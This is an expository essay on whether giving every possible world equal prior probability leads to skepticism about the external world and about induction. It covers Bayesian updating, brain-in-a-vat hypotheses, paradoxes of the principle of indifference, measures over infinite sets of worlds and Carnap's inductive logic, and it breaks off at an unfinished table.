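# Equal Prior Probability for All Possible Worlds and Skepticism About the External World

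## Possible worlds, prior probabilities and skeptical hypotheses

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favor any of them. For example, it gives each face of an unfamiliar die a one-in-six chance of coming up. Philosophers have also asked what happens when each alternative is a possible world, a complete way the whole universe could be. The result seems to be skepticism. Many possible worlds contain someone with exactly your experiences whose beliefs about tables, other people and tomorrow's sunrise are mostly false. If each of these worlds deserves as much initial probability as a world in which those beliefs are true, it is hard to see what would entitle anyone to be confident that they are true.

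### Worlds, degrees of belief and updating

A possible world is a complete way everything could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with a woman working at her desk. Her situation is part of the situation in her house, which is part of the one in her neighborhood, and so on until one reaches a situation that includes all the others, which is the actual world. History could have gone differently (species that survived might have died out, for example), and each way it could have gone would also have been a single all-inclusive situation. A world covers a universe's entire history and determines every fact, including what you are experiencing now. A proposition such as "it will rain tomorrow" is true in some worlds and false in others, so for purposes of probability one can treat it as the set of worlds in which it is true.

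Nobody knows every detail of the actual world, so nobody knows which possible world is actual. Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly a person should believe things and how evidence should change that strength, represents this ignorance by spreading degrees of belief over the possible worlds. These degrees are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and your degree of belief in a proposition is the sum of your degrees of belief in the worlds where it is true. The prior probability of a world or hypothesis is the degree of belief it deserves before you take any evidence into account. In ordinary statistics, "prior" usually means before a particular experiment, with background knowledge already in place, but in the dispute with the skeptic it means before any experience at all. No one has ever been in that position, but the prior represents how much of your confidence rests on something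 other than evidence.

Evidence then works by elimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who learns E should set the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to zero and multiply the rest by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. If you were twice as confident in one world as in another and E is true in both, you should remain twice as confident, because E gives you no ground for distinguishing them.

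Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) illustrates the procedure with a medical example. One patient in five has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. If 100 patients represent 100 equally weighted possibilities, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy, and 18 of the sick and 24 of the healthy test positive. If all you know about a patient is that the test came back positive, you can rule out the other 58 possibilities. Of the 42 that remain, 18 are sick, so the probability of disease is about 43%.

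Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the head count. For two rival hypotheses it takes this form, known as the odds form:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the ratio of the posterior probabilities, which are the probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence. The right side is the ratio of the priors multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so it is a probability of E, not of H. In the medical case, the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4, i.e. a probability of 3/7. The odds form also lets us compare two hypotheses without knowing the probability of the evidence itself. This is useful because it is very hard to say how probable it was, before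 any experience, that you would have exactly the experiences you have had.

### The demon, the vat and the skeptic

A skeptical hypothesis is one on which you have the experiences you actually have, but most of your beliefs about the external world are false. The rival ordinary-world hypothesis is that your experiences come from an external world that is roughly as it appears.

The classic case comes from the end of Descartes's First Meditation (1641), where a demon powerful enough to deceive anyone about almost anything produces the experience of a physical world in a victim who may not have a body. The modern version is a brain in a vat. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, a supercomputer connected to the brain's nerve endings sends it the impulses that external objects would normally cause. The brain's conscious life is indistinguishable from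 the one you have had, but its belief that it has a body is false. The vat case requires only matter and very advanced engineering, and according to the encyclopedia article *Skepticism, Contemporary*, it replaced the demon partly because people who think minds are physical may doubt that the demon case is possible.

Michael Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, distinguishes two meanings of "I am a brain in a vat." On the broad vat hypothesis, you are a brain in a vat that receives experiences of some kind, which could be a lifetime of visual static. On the narrow vat hypothesis, the brain receives experiences like those you have. The skeptic needs the narrow hypothesis because only it fits your evidence closely, but in Huemer's view its specificity gives it a very low prior.

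Skeptics also differ in what they conclude. Some hold that you do not know you have hands, because you cannot be certain you are not in a vat. This requires only that the vat hypothesis have some probability above zero, which Huemer accepts, so he does not dispute it. His target is a more ambitious skeptic, who holds that your beliefs about the external world are not even justified. A vat hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion would be enough for the first conclusion but not for the second. The argument from equal weights is meant to support the second, since if it is right, skeptical worlds take up a large share of the probability.

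Huemer reconstructs the ambitious skeptic's reasoning roughly as follows. You are justified in believing the ordinary-world hypothesis only if you are justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis. Your grounds for rejecting it would have to come either from your experience or from something prior to experience. Experience cannot supply them, because you would have had the same experience in the vat. Nothing prior to experience counts against the vat hypothesis either. So you have no grounds for rejecting it, and you are not justified in believing the ordinary-world hypothesis. In Bayesian terms, the grounds would have to come from the likelihoods or the priors.

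Skepticism about the external world differs from skepticism about induction, which philosophers associate with Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, the inductive skeptic grants that you can know it is sunny today by looking, but doubts that you can know it will be sunny tomorrow. Inferring the next sunrise from past ones requires some principle that things not yet experienced resemble things already experienced. The principle is not a necessary truth, so you cannot deduce it from what you have observed, and an inductive argument for it would have to assume it. The external-world skeptic denies that you know even that it is sunny now, and leaves you with knowledge only of your own mental states, e.g. that it seems sunny. The inductive skeptic appeals to worlds that share the actual world's whole past but differ from it starting tomorrow, whereas a vat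 world need share nothing with the actual one except your experiences.

### Why experience does not change the odds

Take the ordinary-world hypothesis and the narrow vat hypothesis, and spell out both in enough detail that each entails E, the whole of your experience to date. Evidence has probability 1 on any hypothesis that entails it, so both likelihoods are 1, and the odds form reduces to

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{1}{1} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

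The posterior odds equal the prior odds. Whether you start at a thousand to one in favor of the ordinary world or at even odds, your odds will not have changed after a lifetime of looking, touching and asking other people.

Experience can still raise the probability of the ordinary world. Suppose the detailed ordinary-world hypothesis has a prior of 0.002, the detailed vat hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, and your exact course of experience has a prior probability of 0.004. These numbers are far too large, but they are easy to work with. After updating, the ordinary-world hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, which is 250 times its prior. The vat hypothesis has also become 250 times more probable, rising from 0.001 to 0.25. Your experience eliminated many rivals of both hypotheses, and both gained probability in proportion to their priors.

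A complete possible world settles every detail, including whether you have experience E, so the likelihood of E given that world is either 1 or 0 (worlds that contain several observers with your experiences need separate treatment). This answers the objection that the hypotheses entail E only because details were added until they did. Evidence can therefore rule out worlds, but it cannot change the relative probabilities of those that remain. If some of the remaining worlds deserve more confidence than others, they already deserved it before you had any experience.

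Richard Chappell's blog post *Skepticism and Wacky Priors* (2008) applies the same reasoning to induction, with three hypotheses about the sun. In the first, it exploded in 1999. In the other two, history went exactly as it actually did, but the sun rises tomorrow in one and fails to rise in the other. Actual history rules out the explosion and is neutral between the other two hypotheses. Anyone who expects the sunrise must therefore have given more total prior probability to the worlds with our history followed by a sunrise than to the worlds with our history followed by something else. Chappell imagines a "counter-inductivist" with the opposite prior, who treats the same history as strong evidence that the sun will not rise, yet makes no mistake in updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Bayesian epistemology gives a similar example about ravens. After you see a hundred black ravens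 and no exceptions, the rules of coherence and updating allow your confidence that the next one is black to rise, fall or stay the same, depending on your prior.

In the discussion under the post, Chappell mentions one way to resist the derivation for the vat without disputing the algebra. Perhaps you and the brain in the vat do not have the same evidence. If evidence consists of facts you perceive about the world, rather than how things seem to you, then you can update on the fact that you have hands, which would be false on the vat hypothesis. This proposal depends on a contested theory of evidence, and Chappell calls it a curious strategy. It also doesn't help with the sunrise, because both hypotheses there already include the same external facts about the past. The dispute over induction is therefore about priors however evidence is understood, and so is the dispute over the external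 world if evidence consists of how things seem.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest general answer to the question of which priors are reasonable comes from the mathematics of gambling. *The Principle of Indifference* traces the rule to Jacob Bernoulli, who held in a book of 1713 that any ball in an urn is as likely to come out as any other, because there is no reason why one should come out more readily. Pierre-Simon Laplace built the idea into his definition of probability in *Essay on probabilities*, where we reduce the events to cases we are "equally undecided about" and divide the number of favorable cases by the number of all cases. Johannes von Kries named the rule the principle of insufficient reason in 1886. John Maynard Keynes thought this label "clumsy and unsatisfactory" and renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He held that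 if you know of no reason for asserting one of several alternatives rather than another, they are equally probable relative to what you know. In the same chapter, he showed that careless use of the rule leads to contradictions, since one can often divide the same possibilities up in several ways. For a similar reason, Huemer accepts the rule only where there is an especially natural partition, which is a division of the possibilities into alternatives of which exactly one is true.

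The rule is meant to keep prior probabilities from being arbitrary. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a die except that it looks symmetrical gives the six a probability of one half. They have no reason to favor the six over the three, and whatever led them to pick it has no bearing on how the die will land. Unequal weights without a reason are arbitrary, and equal weights appear to be the only assignment that avoids this. Objective Bayesians, who require priors to be free from bias, conclude that you ought to give the six one sixth. Subjective Bayesians, who allow any coherent prior, say only that you may.

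Keynes noticed a gap in this reasoning. It infers that two probabilities are equal from the lack of any ground for calling them unequal, which follows only if every two probabilities are comparable, and Keynes denied that they are. If you draw a ball from an urn that you know holds five white and five black balls, the principle of indifference gives white a probability of one half. It gives the same probability for an urn of ten black and white balls whose mixture you don't know, which seems to ignore how much less you know about the second urn. Some Bayesians who share Keynes's worry would let you assign white an interval of probabilities in the second case, running from 0 to 1. This weakens the principle but does little to support common sense, because someone whose probability of being a brain in a vat is spread over a wide interval is not yet entitled to be confident of having hands.

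The skeptic can point out that your experience favors none of the worlds that fit it over the others. If nothing prior to experience favors any of them either, the principle of indifference seems to require an equal-weight prior, which gives every possible world in the chosen set the same probability. In *Indifference*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a closely related proposal, that you should give equal credence to every possibility compatible with your evidence. He rejects it because it leads to skepticism, since it would presumably require rather high credence that you are in a vat or that induction fails. This objection gives a reason to reject the principle only to people who are already sure they are not in a vat. Schwarz also grants that skepticism about the external world is not irrational in the way that accepting a contradiction is, and a skeptic may well accept this consequence and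 keep the principle.

Before you throw a die, you know from long experience with solid objects that it has six faces and that they are alike in the relevant respects. Nobody has that sort of experience with possible worlds, so it is unclear whether the principle of indifference applies to them.

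## Choosing which possible worlds to count, and how finely

To assign equal prior probabilities, we must first decide which worlds to count and, if the alternatives are coarser than complete worlds, how to group them. Philosophers of probability call the set of cases being counted the reference class. Both decisions change the resulting probabilities, often by a lot, so a skeptic who gives vat worlds a large share of the probability has to defend these choices, just as an opponent does.

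### Logically, metaphysically and epistemically possible worlds

The widest class of possible worlds contains every complete description that breaks no rule of formal logic. It includes a world with a ball that is both red all over and green all over, because formal logic ignores what "red" and "green" mean. The metaphysically possible worlds are the ways reality could have been. Most philosophers would exclude the world with the ball, and many would also exclude any world in which water is not H2O, because they think being H2O is what makes a liquid water. The epistemically possible worlds are those that a given thinker cannot rule out. In 1700, everyone had to leave open that water is a chemical element, even if that was never metaphysically possible. This class differs from person to person and shrinks as evidence comes in. A prior that precedes all experience has to use the largest version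 of this class, which contains every world that reasoning alone cannot rule out.

Giving equal weight to every world in too wide a class leads to absurd results. In *The Ineffability of Induction*, David Builes illustrates this with a parody in which a skeptic asks you to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4. The skeptic claims that for every real number r there is a possibility in which 2 + 2 = r, and that you have no reason to think the actual r is 4. The argument is unconvincing because there are no such possibilities. A skeptic about the external world therefore needs a reason to count brain-in-a-vat worlds that does not also admit worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, and a skeptic about induction needs a similar reason to count worlds where apples start falling upward.

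Builes looks for a way to exclude worlds where apples fall upward. Physics describes what matter does but not what it is like in itself, so when you picture an apple suddenly rising, you picture its motion and leave out its intrinsic nature. Suppose these intrinsic natures are the source of matter's powers, and no nature could give matter a power that changes for no reason. Then the world you seemed to picture is not possible. Builes allows that this hypothesis may be fairly implausible, and he relies only on the fact that nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. But nobody can rule out its negation that way either, so someone unsure whether irregular worlds are metaphysically possible still has to count them as epistemically possible.

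### Does the skeptic need evidence that vat worlds are possible?

In *Global scepticism, underdetermination and metaphysical possibility*, Luca Moretti argues that the skeptic cannot take for granted that skeptical worlds are possible. He targets the underdetermination argument, which is closely related to the reasoning Huemer attributes to the ambitious skeptic. It starts from the claim that when you seem to see an apple, your experience justifies believing there is an apple no more than it justifies believing a skeptical alternative, e.g. that a demon is making you hallucinate one and hiding the deception.

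Moretti rejects the claim that the experience supports both hypotheses equally. He follows James Pryor's dogmatism, the view that an experience gives you some justification for believing what it represents, without your needing prior reason to believe anything else. An experience as of an apple therefore gives you some justification for believing that there is an apple in front of you and, since whatever is true is possible, a reason to believe that there could be one. No experience represents the demon, so the demon hypothesis can get support only indirectly, because the demon would cause you to have the apple experience. Moretti holds that indirect support of this kind requires some independent reason to think the hypothesis metaphysically possible. The skeptic's usual reason is that we can conceive of the demon. If conceivability is not evidence of possibility, the experience supports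 the apple hypothesis but not the demon hypothesis.

Moretti doubts that conceivability is evidence of possibility, since nobody has explained why the things we can imagine should match the ways a mind-independent world could be. We can explain causally why perception is reliable, but we seem to have no comparable explanation for imagination. One reply is that a vat scenario only rearranges things we know to exist, such as brains and computers. Moretti answers that the required machine might be impossible, because simulating even the act of grabbing a chair might mean processing too much data in too little time. He adds that someone who doubts the whole external world cannot appeal to knowledge of brains and computers.

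The argument is less damaging to the skeptic when we put it in terms of probability. Moretti points out that a hypothesis cannot be more probable than its own possibility:

$$P(H) \leq P(H \text{ is possible})$$

Moretti says that if you have no evidence about whether the demon is possible, the right-hand side is zero or has no definite value. The probability of the demon hypothesis is then also zero or indefinite, and updating on experience cannot change that. But the inequality holds for apples too. Before any experience, you have no more evidence that apples are possible than that demons are, so the same calculation would leave the apple hypothesis at zero or without a value. Moretti avoids this result because he lets perception justify the belief about the apple directly, without relying on a prior. The apple hypothesis therefore gets its advantage from dogmatism, and the point about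 possibility only protects that advantage from the demon hypothesis. A skeptic who takes your evidence to be how things seem has already rejected dogmatism.

Moretti also considers the objection that the principle of indifference gives "the demon is possible" and "the demon is not possible" a probability of one half each. He replies that degrees of belief not supported by evidence are not epistemically rational. But no evidence supports any prior, so his reply would make every prior irrational, including one that favors the ordinary world.

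A case that Moretti takes from James Beebe raises a further difficulty. Descartes imagined an omnipotent being who deceives him even about simple arithmetic. 2 + 3 is 5 in every possible world, yet Beebe thinks this hypothesis still threatens our knowledge of arithmetic. Moretti answers that skeptical arguments of this kind are not versions of the underdetermination argument. That seems right, but an argument from equal weights concerns degrees of belief, and people can reasonably have some confidence in claims that turn out to be impossible, such as that water is an element.

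Moretti's doubts do lower the probability that you are in a vat. Suppose that, given your experience, you are 90% confident that vat worlds are impossible, and that if they are possible you would be 99% confident that you are in one. Your confidence that you are in a vat should then be 0.1 × 0.99, or about 10%. This is far less than the ambitious skeptic wants but far more than most people would accept. The doubts do little against a skeptic about induction, who grants that there are apples and that things sometimes rise, and can construct the irregular worlds from those.

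### How the division changes the answer

The split between "the demon is possible" and "the demon is not possible" faces an old problem, which is that indifference gives different probabilities depending on how the alternatives are divided. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover is red, blue or green. If the alternatives are red and not red, indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. If they are red, blue and green, it gives red 1/3. John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, retells Keynes's version, in which you know nothing about the color. Dividing the alternatives into red and not red gives red 1/2, and the same method gives black 1/2 and blue 1/2. These colors exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 3/2.

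Spreading probability evenly can give conflicting answers even when no alternatives are lumped together under a "not," as an example from Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) shows. Sue took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If you spread probability evenly over the possible durations, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2, because 1 to 1.5 hours is half of the range from 1 to 2. But the same facts can be described by her average speed, which was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. A trip of an hour and a half means an average of 66⅔ miles per hour, so Sue took less time than that if her speed was between 66⅔ and 100. That interval covers two thirds of the range, so spreading probability evenly over the speeds gives 2/3.

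Bas van Fraassen's cube factory has the same structure. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and you want the probability that the next cube has a side of less than half a foot. Indifference over side lengths gives 1/2. These are the cubes with a face area of less than a quarter of a square foot, so indifference over areas gives 1/4. Indifference over volumes, as in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, gives 1/8.

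Giving up the principle altogether also has a drawback. Schwarz gives the example of a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Being sure without evidence that the gardener did it seems as arbitrary as favoring six on an unfamiliar die. So it would help to know what makes some ways of dividing up the possibilities better than others.

Huemer discusses a playing card in a stranger's pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. But if you first divide the cards into threes, fours and everything else, giving each group 1/3, and then divide the fours into clubs and non-clubs, the answer is 1/6. If you divide the cards only into the four of clubs and every other card, it is 1/2. Nobody is puzzled by this, because the 52-way division is clearly the natural one. But neither duration nor speed seems the more natural way to describe Sue's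 trip.

Robert Smithson (2017), in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, explains why the crude division between "the three of clubs" and "not the three of clubs" is bad. The second alternative covers 51 narrower hypotheses, each on a par with "the three of clubs," so giving the two sides equal probability makes one card as probable as the other 51 combined. Smithson turns this into a symmetry constraint. At a given level of description, such as types of card, a hypothesis is level-specific if no narrower hypothesis at that level entails it. "The three of clubs" is level-specific, and "a club" is not. Smithson allows the principle of indifference to be applied to a division only if all its alternatives are level-specific, or if each of them splits into the same number of level-specific ones. This permits the division into 52 cards and the division into four suits of 13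 cards each, but not the division between one card and the rest.

If all possible worlds must have equal prior probability, neither side can simply assign 1/2 each to the ordinary-world hypothesis and the vat hypothesis. Both hypotheses cover a great many complete worlds, and the even split satisfies the constraint only if they cover equally many. Nobody has shown that they do, so the skeptic has to compare the worlds each hypothesis covers.

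Smithson later adds a second requirement, that the alternatives all vary along the same parameter. Otherwise a family of hypotheses with one member for every number between 0 and 1 would outweigh a family whose members use only the numbers 0 and 1, merely by being more numerous. He also says that the constraint does not settle the cube factory problem, and that it applies only after we have chosen a level of description. Huemer proposes to make that choice by applying indifference at the level that explains the others. Schwarz suggests instead that propositions deserve equal priors when they are equally simple and equally specific. This rule needs a privileged language for measuring simplicity, and he admits that he is unsure what it implies about the cubes.

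### Do complete worlds solve the problem?

Since the trouble comes from grouping, a natural repair is to divide the possibilities as finely as they go. Possible worlds seem suited to this because a complete world cannot be divided into narrower alternatives. Builes imagines that God shows you two books, each describing a complete possible world, and tells you that one of them describes the actual world. The books agree about everything up to now, but the future is regular in one and becomes chaotic in the other. Two worlds can be divided in only one way, so the conflicts above cannot arise, and Builes thinks there is at least some pressure to give each book a probability of one half.

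Even when there are finitely many worlds, we must decide how finely to divide them. Suppose two worlds differ only in that two exactly similar particles have swapped places. Counting them as two worlds rather than one gives extra weight to arrangements that permit many swaps. Norton's discussion of coins casts doubt on the idea that a finer division is always better. With two coins in front of you, treating each possible number of heads as equally likely gives "one head" a probability of 1/3, while the finer division, which distinguishes heads-tails from tails-heads, gives it 1/2. The finer division is right for tossed coins, but only because we know that people toss coins fairly and that one toss does not affect the other. If the coins are in a collector's display, the collector probably wants to show both sides, so one head is close to certain.

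In other cases there is no finest division. Norton's example is color, since one can always cut a band of wavelengths into narrower bands. If we assign equal probability to equal bands of wavelength, 400–500 nanometers gets the same probability as 600–700. If we use equal bands of frequency instead, the first band gets more than twice the probability of the second, because it covers more than twice the range of frequencies. Complete worlds have the same problem wherever they differ continuously. The next cube has an exact side length in each complete world, but there is such a world for every length between 0 and 1 foot, and we can't tell from a list of them all whether cubes with sides under half a foot should get probability 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8.

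### Infinitely many worlds

An infinite set of worlds causes trouble for equal weights even without continuous quantities. A set is countably infinite if its members can form an endless list with a first, a second, a third and so on. Standard probability theory includes an axiom called countable additivity, under which the probability that one of the worlds on such a list is actual equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Sylvia Wenmackers (2023) explains in *Uniform probability in cosmology* why this axiom rules out equal weights. Suppose every world on the list has the same probability p. The probabilities must sum to 1, but the sum is zero if p is zero and grows without limit if p is any positive number.

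One can keep the equal weights by giving up part of the standard theory. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used this case to argue against countable additivity. Without that axiom, each world can have probability 0 even though the whole list has probability 1. Other theories allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Wenmackers thinks several such theories can have legitimate uses, but warns that their results may still depend on how we label or order the cases.

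This dependence undermines a popular version of the skeptic's argument. A brain in a vat could have any of countless operators in any of countless laboratories, so it seems that for each ordinary world there must be many vat worlds, and therefore that most worlds are vat worlds. Suppose there are infinitely many of each, in two lists O₁, O₂, O₃… and V₁, V₂, V₃…. If we merge the lists by alternating between them, about half of any long initial stretch consists of vat worlds. If we instead put 99 vat worlds after each ordinary world, the share of vat worlds is 99%, and if we reverse the roles, it is 1%. Each merged list contains every world exactly once, so all three describe the same set. We can also match each ordinary world with 99 vat worlds of its own, or each vat world with 99 ordinary worlds of its own, with none left over either way.

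Mathematicians do say that half of the natural numbers are even. They take the proportion of members of a set A among the first n numbers and let n grow:

$$d(A) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\#(A \cap \{1, 2, \ldots, n\})}{n}$$

Half of the whole numbers are even if you count them in their usual order. If you instead list two odd numbers, then one even number, then two odd numbers and so on, the proportion of even numbers tends to 1/3. The usual order is an obvious choice for numbers, but possible worlds have no comparable order to support a claim about what proportion of them are skeptical.

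Cosmologists have the same difficulty with theories on which inflation produces infinitely many universes. Alexander Pruss (2013), in *The Measure Problem*, describes a version in which infinitely many observers make a certain observation, infinitely many do not, and the two infinities are the same size. *Modal Realism and Anthropic Reasoning* likewise holds that comparing such sets of observers requires special assumptions.

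Builes proves that favoring the ordinary world over each rival by a finite factor still leaves it with zero probability. Given the exact state of the universe at its start, only one world develops according to the deterministic law that all scientists accept. Uncountably many other worlds (more than any list could contain) share its past and then deviate. We can give the lawful world more weight than each deviant by any finite factor, and the factor can vary, such as a million to one against one rival and a billion to one against another. But since there are uncountably many rivals, there must be some number m such that infinitely many of them each have at least 1/m times the weight of the lawful world. Those rivals alone have infinite total weight, so the lawful world's share of the probability is zero.

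However, the zero probability applies to a single, exactly specified world. The belief that a dropped apple will accelerate at roughly 9.8 meters per second squared is true in uncountably many worlds, and the theorem does not determine what probability that whole set should have. Peter van Inwagen's argument for why there is something rather than nothing is open to a similar complaint. He holds that there is at most one empty world, that there are infinitely many worlds if there is more than one, and that all are equally probable, so the probability of there being nothing is zero. By that reasoning, every other world, including ours, also has probability zero. *Something Rather Than Nothing* (2021) reports that critics reject both the assumption that there is only one empty world and the assumption that all worlds are equally probable.

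### What a measure adds

The probability of a set of worlds can be settled by a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets as length does to parts of a line. If the total size is finite, "equal weight" can mean that sets of equal size get equal probability. Wenmackers points out that this works for the numbers between 0 and 1. It fails for the entire number line, which we can cut into a countable infinity of segments of length one, all of which would need the same probability.

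The choice of measure determines how much probability skeptical worlds get. Suppose that each world in some set corresponds to a number x between 0 and 1, and that the worlds with x below 1/2 are ordinary and the rest skeptical. If probability is uniform over x, the ordinary worlds get 1/2. Now relabel each world with y = x⁷. Each world still has its own number between 0 and 1, but the ordinary worlds are now those with y below 1/128, so uniform probability over y gives them less than 1%. Relabeling with the seventh root of x instead gives them about 91%. The cube factory example has the same structure, with side length as x and area as x². Each of these assignments is uniform over some labeling, so neither the skeptic nor the defender of common sense can claim that indifference alone requires their measure.

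So the choice of measure needs a justification. In physics, a measure is often justified because it fits well with laws that we have confirmed by experiment, but nobody assigning priors before all experience can appeal to that. Another approach is to use symmetries. If moving everything in a world one meter to the left makes no relevant difference, then a measure should give the moved worlds the same size as the originals. Jason Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, says that the principle of indifference has no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory, and he builds a system of inductive logic to give it one, based on permutations of the symbols that describe a problem. Symmetries can justify equal probabilities for worlds that differ by a shift or a swap of names. But no obvious shift or swap turns an ordinary world into a vat world, so symmetry seems unlikely to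 determine how much weight vat worlds should have relative to ordinary ones.

Norton thinks the mistake is to represent complete ignorance by probabilities. He accepts that if you have no reason to prefer one possibility to another, you should not prefer it. But he would express this by giving every contingent claim the same degree of support, even when one claim is only one of the ways another could be true. For two coin tosses, "heads then tails" would get as much support as "exactly one head." Probabilities cannot work this way if "tails then heads" has a probability above zero. If Norton is right, the skeptic cannot conclude that you are probably in a vat. But you cannot conclude that you are probably not in one either, which is enough for a skeptic who claims only that your ordinary beliefs lack justification.

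### Checks on a proposed set of worlds

A proposal that gives possible worlds equal probability should list alternatives that exclude each other, leave nothing out, and are equally specific. A simple list of three worlds, one ordinary, one with a vat and one with a demon, each with a probability of 1/3, does not meet these requirements. It leaves out other possibilities, such as that all of history is a dream or that the universe came into existence five minutes ago. Each item also describes a large family of worlds, and there is no apparent reason to think the families are the same size.

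The choice of which worlds to count should also have a reason, and that reason cannot depend on what is in dispute. One may exclude a world where 2 + 2 = 5 because reasoning alone rules it out. But one may not exclude brain-in-a-vat worlds on the grounds that brains die outside bodies, since we learned that by observing the external world. Likewise, the skeptic may not include them on the grounds that modern computers are powerful.

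If the worlds vary continuously, it helps to check whether their probabilities change when they are described using a different but equally natural quantity. If the probabilities change, or if the set of worlds is infinite for any other reason, the proposal needs a measure or an order, and a defense of it that doesn't depend on which side it favors. The measure should also give positive probability to the experiences you want to learn from, because updating divides by that probability. If a world contains several people with your experiences, we also need to know whether to count it once or once for each of them. This requires considering centered worlds, which are worlds with a marked person and time.

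Small artificial universes can pass all of these checks. Suppose that all that ever happens is one process that occurs ten times and produces either A or B each time. Then there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete worlds, one for each sequence of outcomes. They are equally specific, exclude each other and exhaust the possibilities, and because there are finitely many, each can be given a probability of 1/1,024 without a measure.

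## Checking what equal weights imply for prediction

In an artificial universe where a single process produces either A or B each time it occurs, we can work out exactly what someone with an equal-weight prior should predict. If the process occurs only three times, there are eight possible worlds:

AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA, BBB

Each of the eight worlds has a prior probability of 1/8. The third outcome is A in four of them, so before you observe anything, the probability that it will be A is 1/2. If the first two outcomes are both A, only AAA and AAB remain. Updating keeps their weights equal, so the probability of a third A is still 1/2. The same is true whatever the first two outcomes are, because one of the two remaining worlds continues with A and the other with B.

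### The proof for any number of outcomes

Suppose the process occurs n times, all 2ⁿ sequences have equal weight, and you have seen the first i outcomes, where i is less than n. One sequence remains for each way of filling the other n − i places, which makes 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ sequences. If the next outcome is A, n − i − 1 places are still open, so A comes next in 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ of them. Therefore

$$P(\text{A next} \mid \text{first } i \text{ outcomes}) = \frac{2^{\,n-i-1}}{2^{\,n-i}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

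The result doesn't depend on which outcomes you saw or on how many. With k possible outcomes instead of two, the same count gives each a probability of 1/k. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example. An unknown rule maps each of 19 inputs, numbered 0 to 18, to one of 19 outputs with the same numbers. You learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19¹⁶ rules that fit these data, 19¹⁵ map 0 to any given output, so equal weights give a probability of only 1/19 to the output most people would guess, which is 0.

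Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* compares this prior to the beliefs of someone who knows that a coin is fair. Fifty heads in a row give that person no reason to expect either heads or tails on the next flip. The inductive skeptic reasons the same way, whereas a counter-inductivist would take the run as a reason to expect tails. Huemer compares counter-inductivism to Russian roulette, where each time the gun doesn't fire, a shot on the next pull becomes more likely.

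Equal weights do allow some changes of belief. If the process occurs ten times, the probability that all ten outcomes are A starts at 1/1,024 and reaches 1/2 after nine As. But it rises only because you have observed nine of the ten outcomes, and the tenth is still as uncertain as it was at the start.

The proof also assumes that the set of worlds includes every combination of past and future. If AAB were not among the possible worlds, two As would make a third certain, even with equal weights. But AAB has to be counted because reasoning alone does not rule it out, just as it does not rule out Builes's irregular worlds.

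### A thousand ravens

Schwarz imagines that there are 1,000 ravens in the world and that we have seen 100 of them, all black. Most people would then be fairly confident that all the ravens are black. Suppose that every raven is either black or white and that every coloring of the 1,000 has the same prior probability. The observations leave 2⁹⁰⁰ colorings, one for each way of coloring the 900 unseen ravens, and all the ravens are black in only one of them. The probability that all are black is therefore

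$$2^{-900} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-271}$$

The probability that the next raven is black is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 for the last raven if the first 999 had all been black.

Someone with this prior also has a firm opinion about the flock as a whole. In about 96% of the ways to color the 900 unseen ravens, between 420 and 480 are black. So after seeing a hundred ravens, all black, a person who began with no reason to favor any coloring is nearly certain that about half of the unseen ravens are white. This near-certainty makes it hard to see the equal prior as a state of ignorance about ravens.

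The figure of 1/2 depends on there being two possible colors. With ten, the probability that the next raven is black would be 1/10, and the probability that all are black would be 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. The choice of alternatives therefore affects the probability, as it did with the color of the book. But under either division, observing a hundred black ravens doesn't change the probability that the next one is black.

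### Carnap's two measures

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studies how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, using simple languages that have names for individuals and words for their properties. A state description in such a language specifies which of the properties each individual has. With three individuals and one property F, there are eight state descriptions, which correspond to the eight sequences above.

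Carnap granted that, before any experience, there seems to be no reason to consider one state description less probable than another, and that equal weights on state descriptions give a simpler definition than the one he preferred. But he objected to their consequence for prediction. If there are 101 individuals and the first 100 are all F, the probability that the last is F is 1/2, the same as if 50 of them, or none, had been F. To adopt this measure, he wrote, would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future." Carnap believed that Wittgenstein had proposed the same measure in the *Tractatus* without working out its consequences.

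Carnap's alternative gives equal weight to structure descriptions. A structure description specifies how many individuals have each combination of properties, but not which ones. With three individuals and one property F, there are four structure descriptions, in which three, two, one or none of the individuals are F. Carnap gives each a probability of 1/4 and divides it equally among its state descriptions.

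| Number of Fs | State descriptions | Weight of each, if state descriptions are equal | Weight of each, if structure descriptions are equal |
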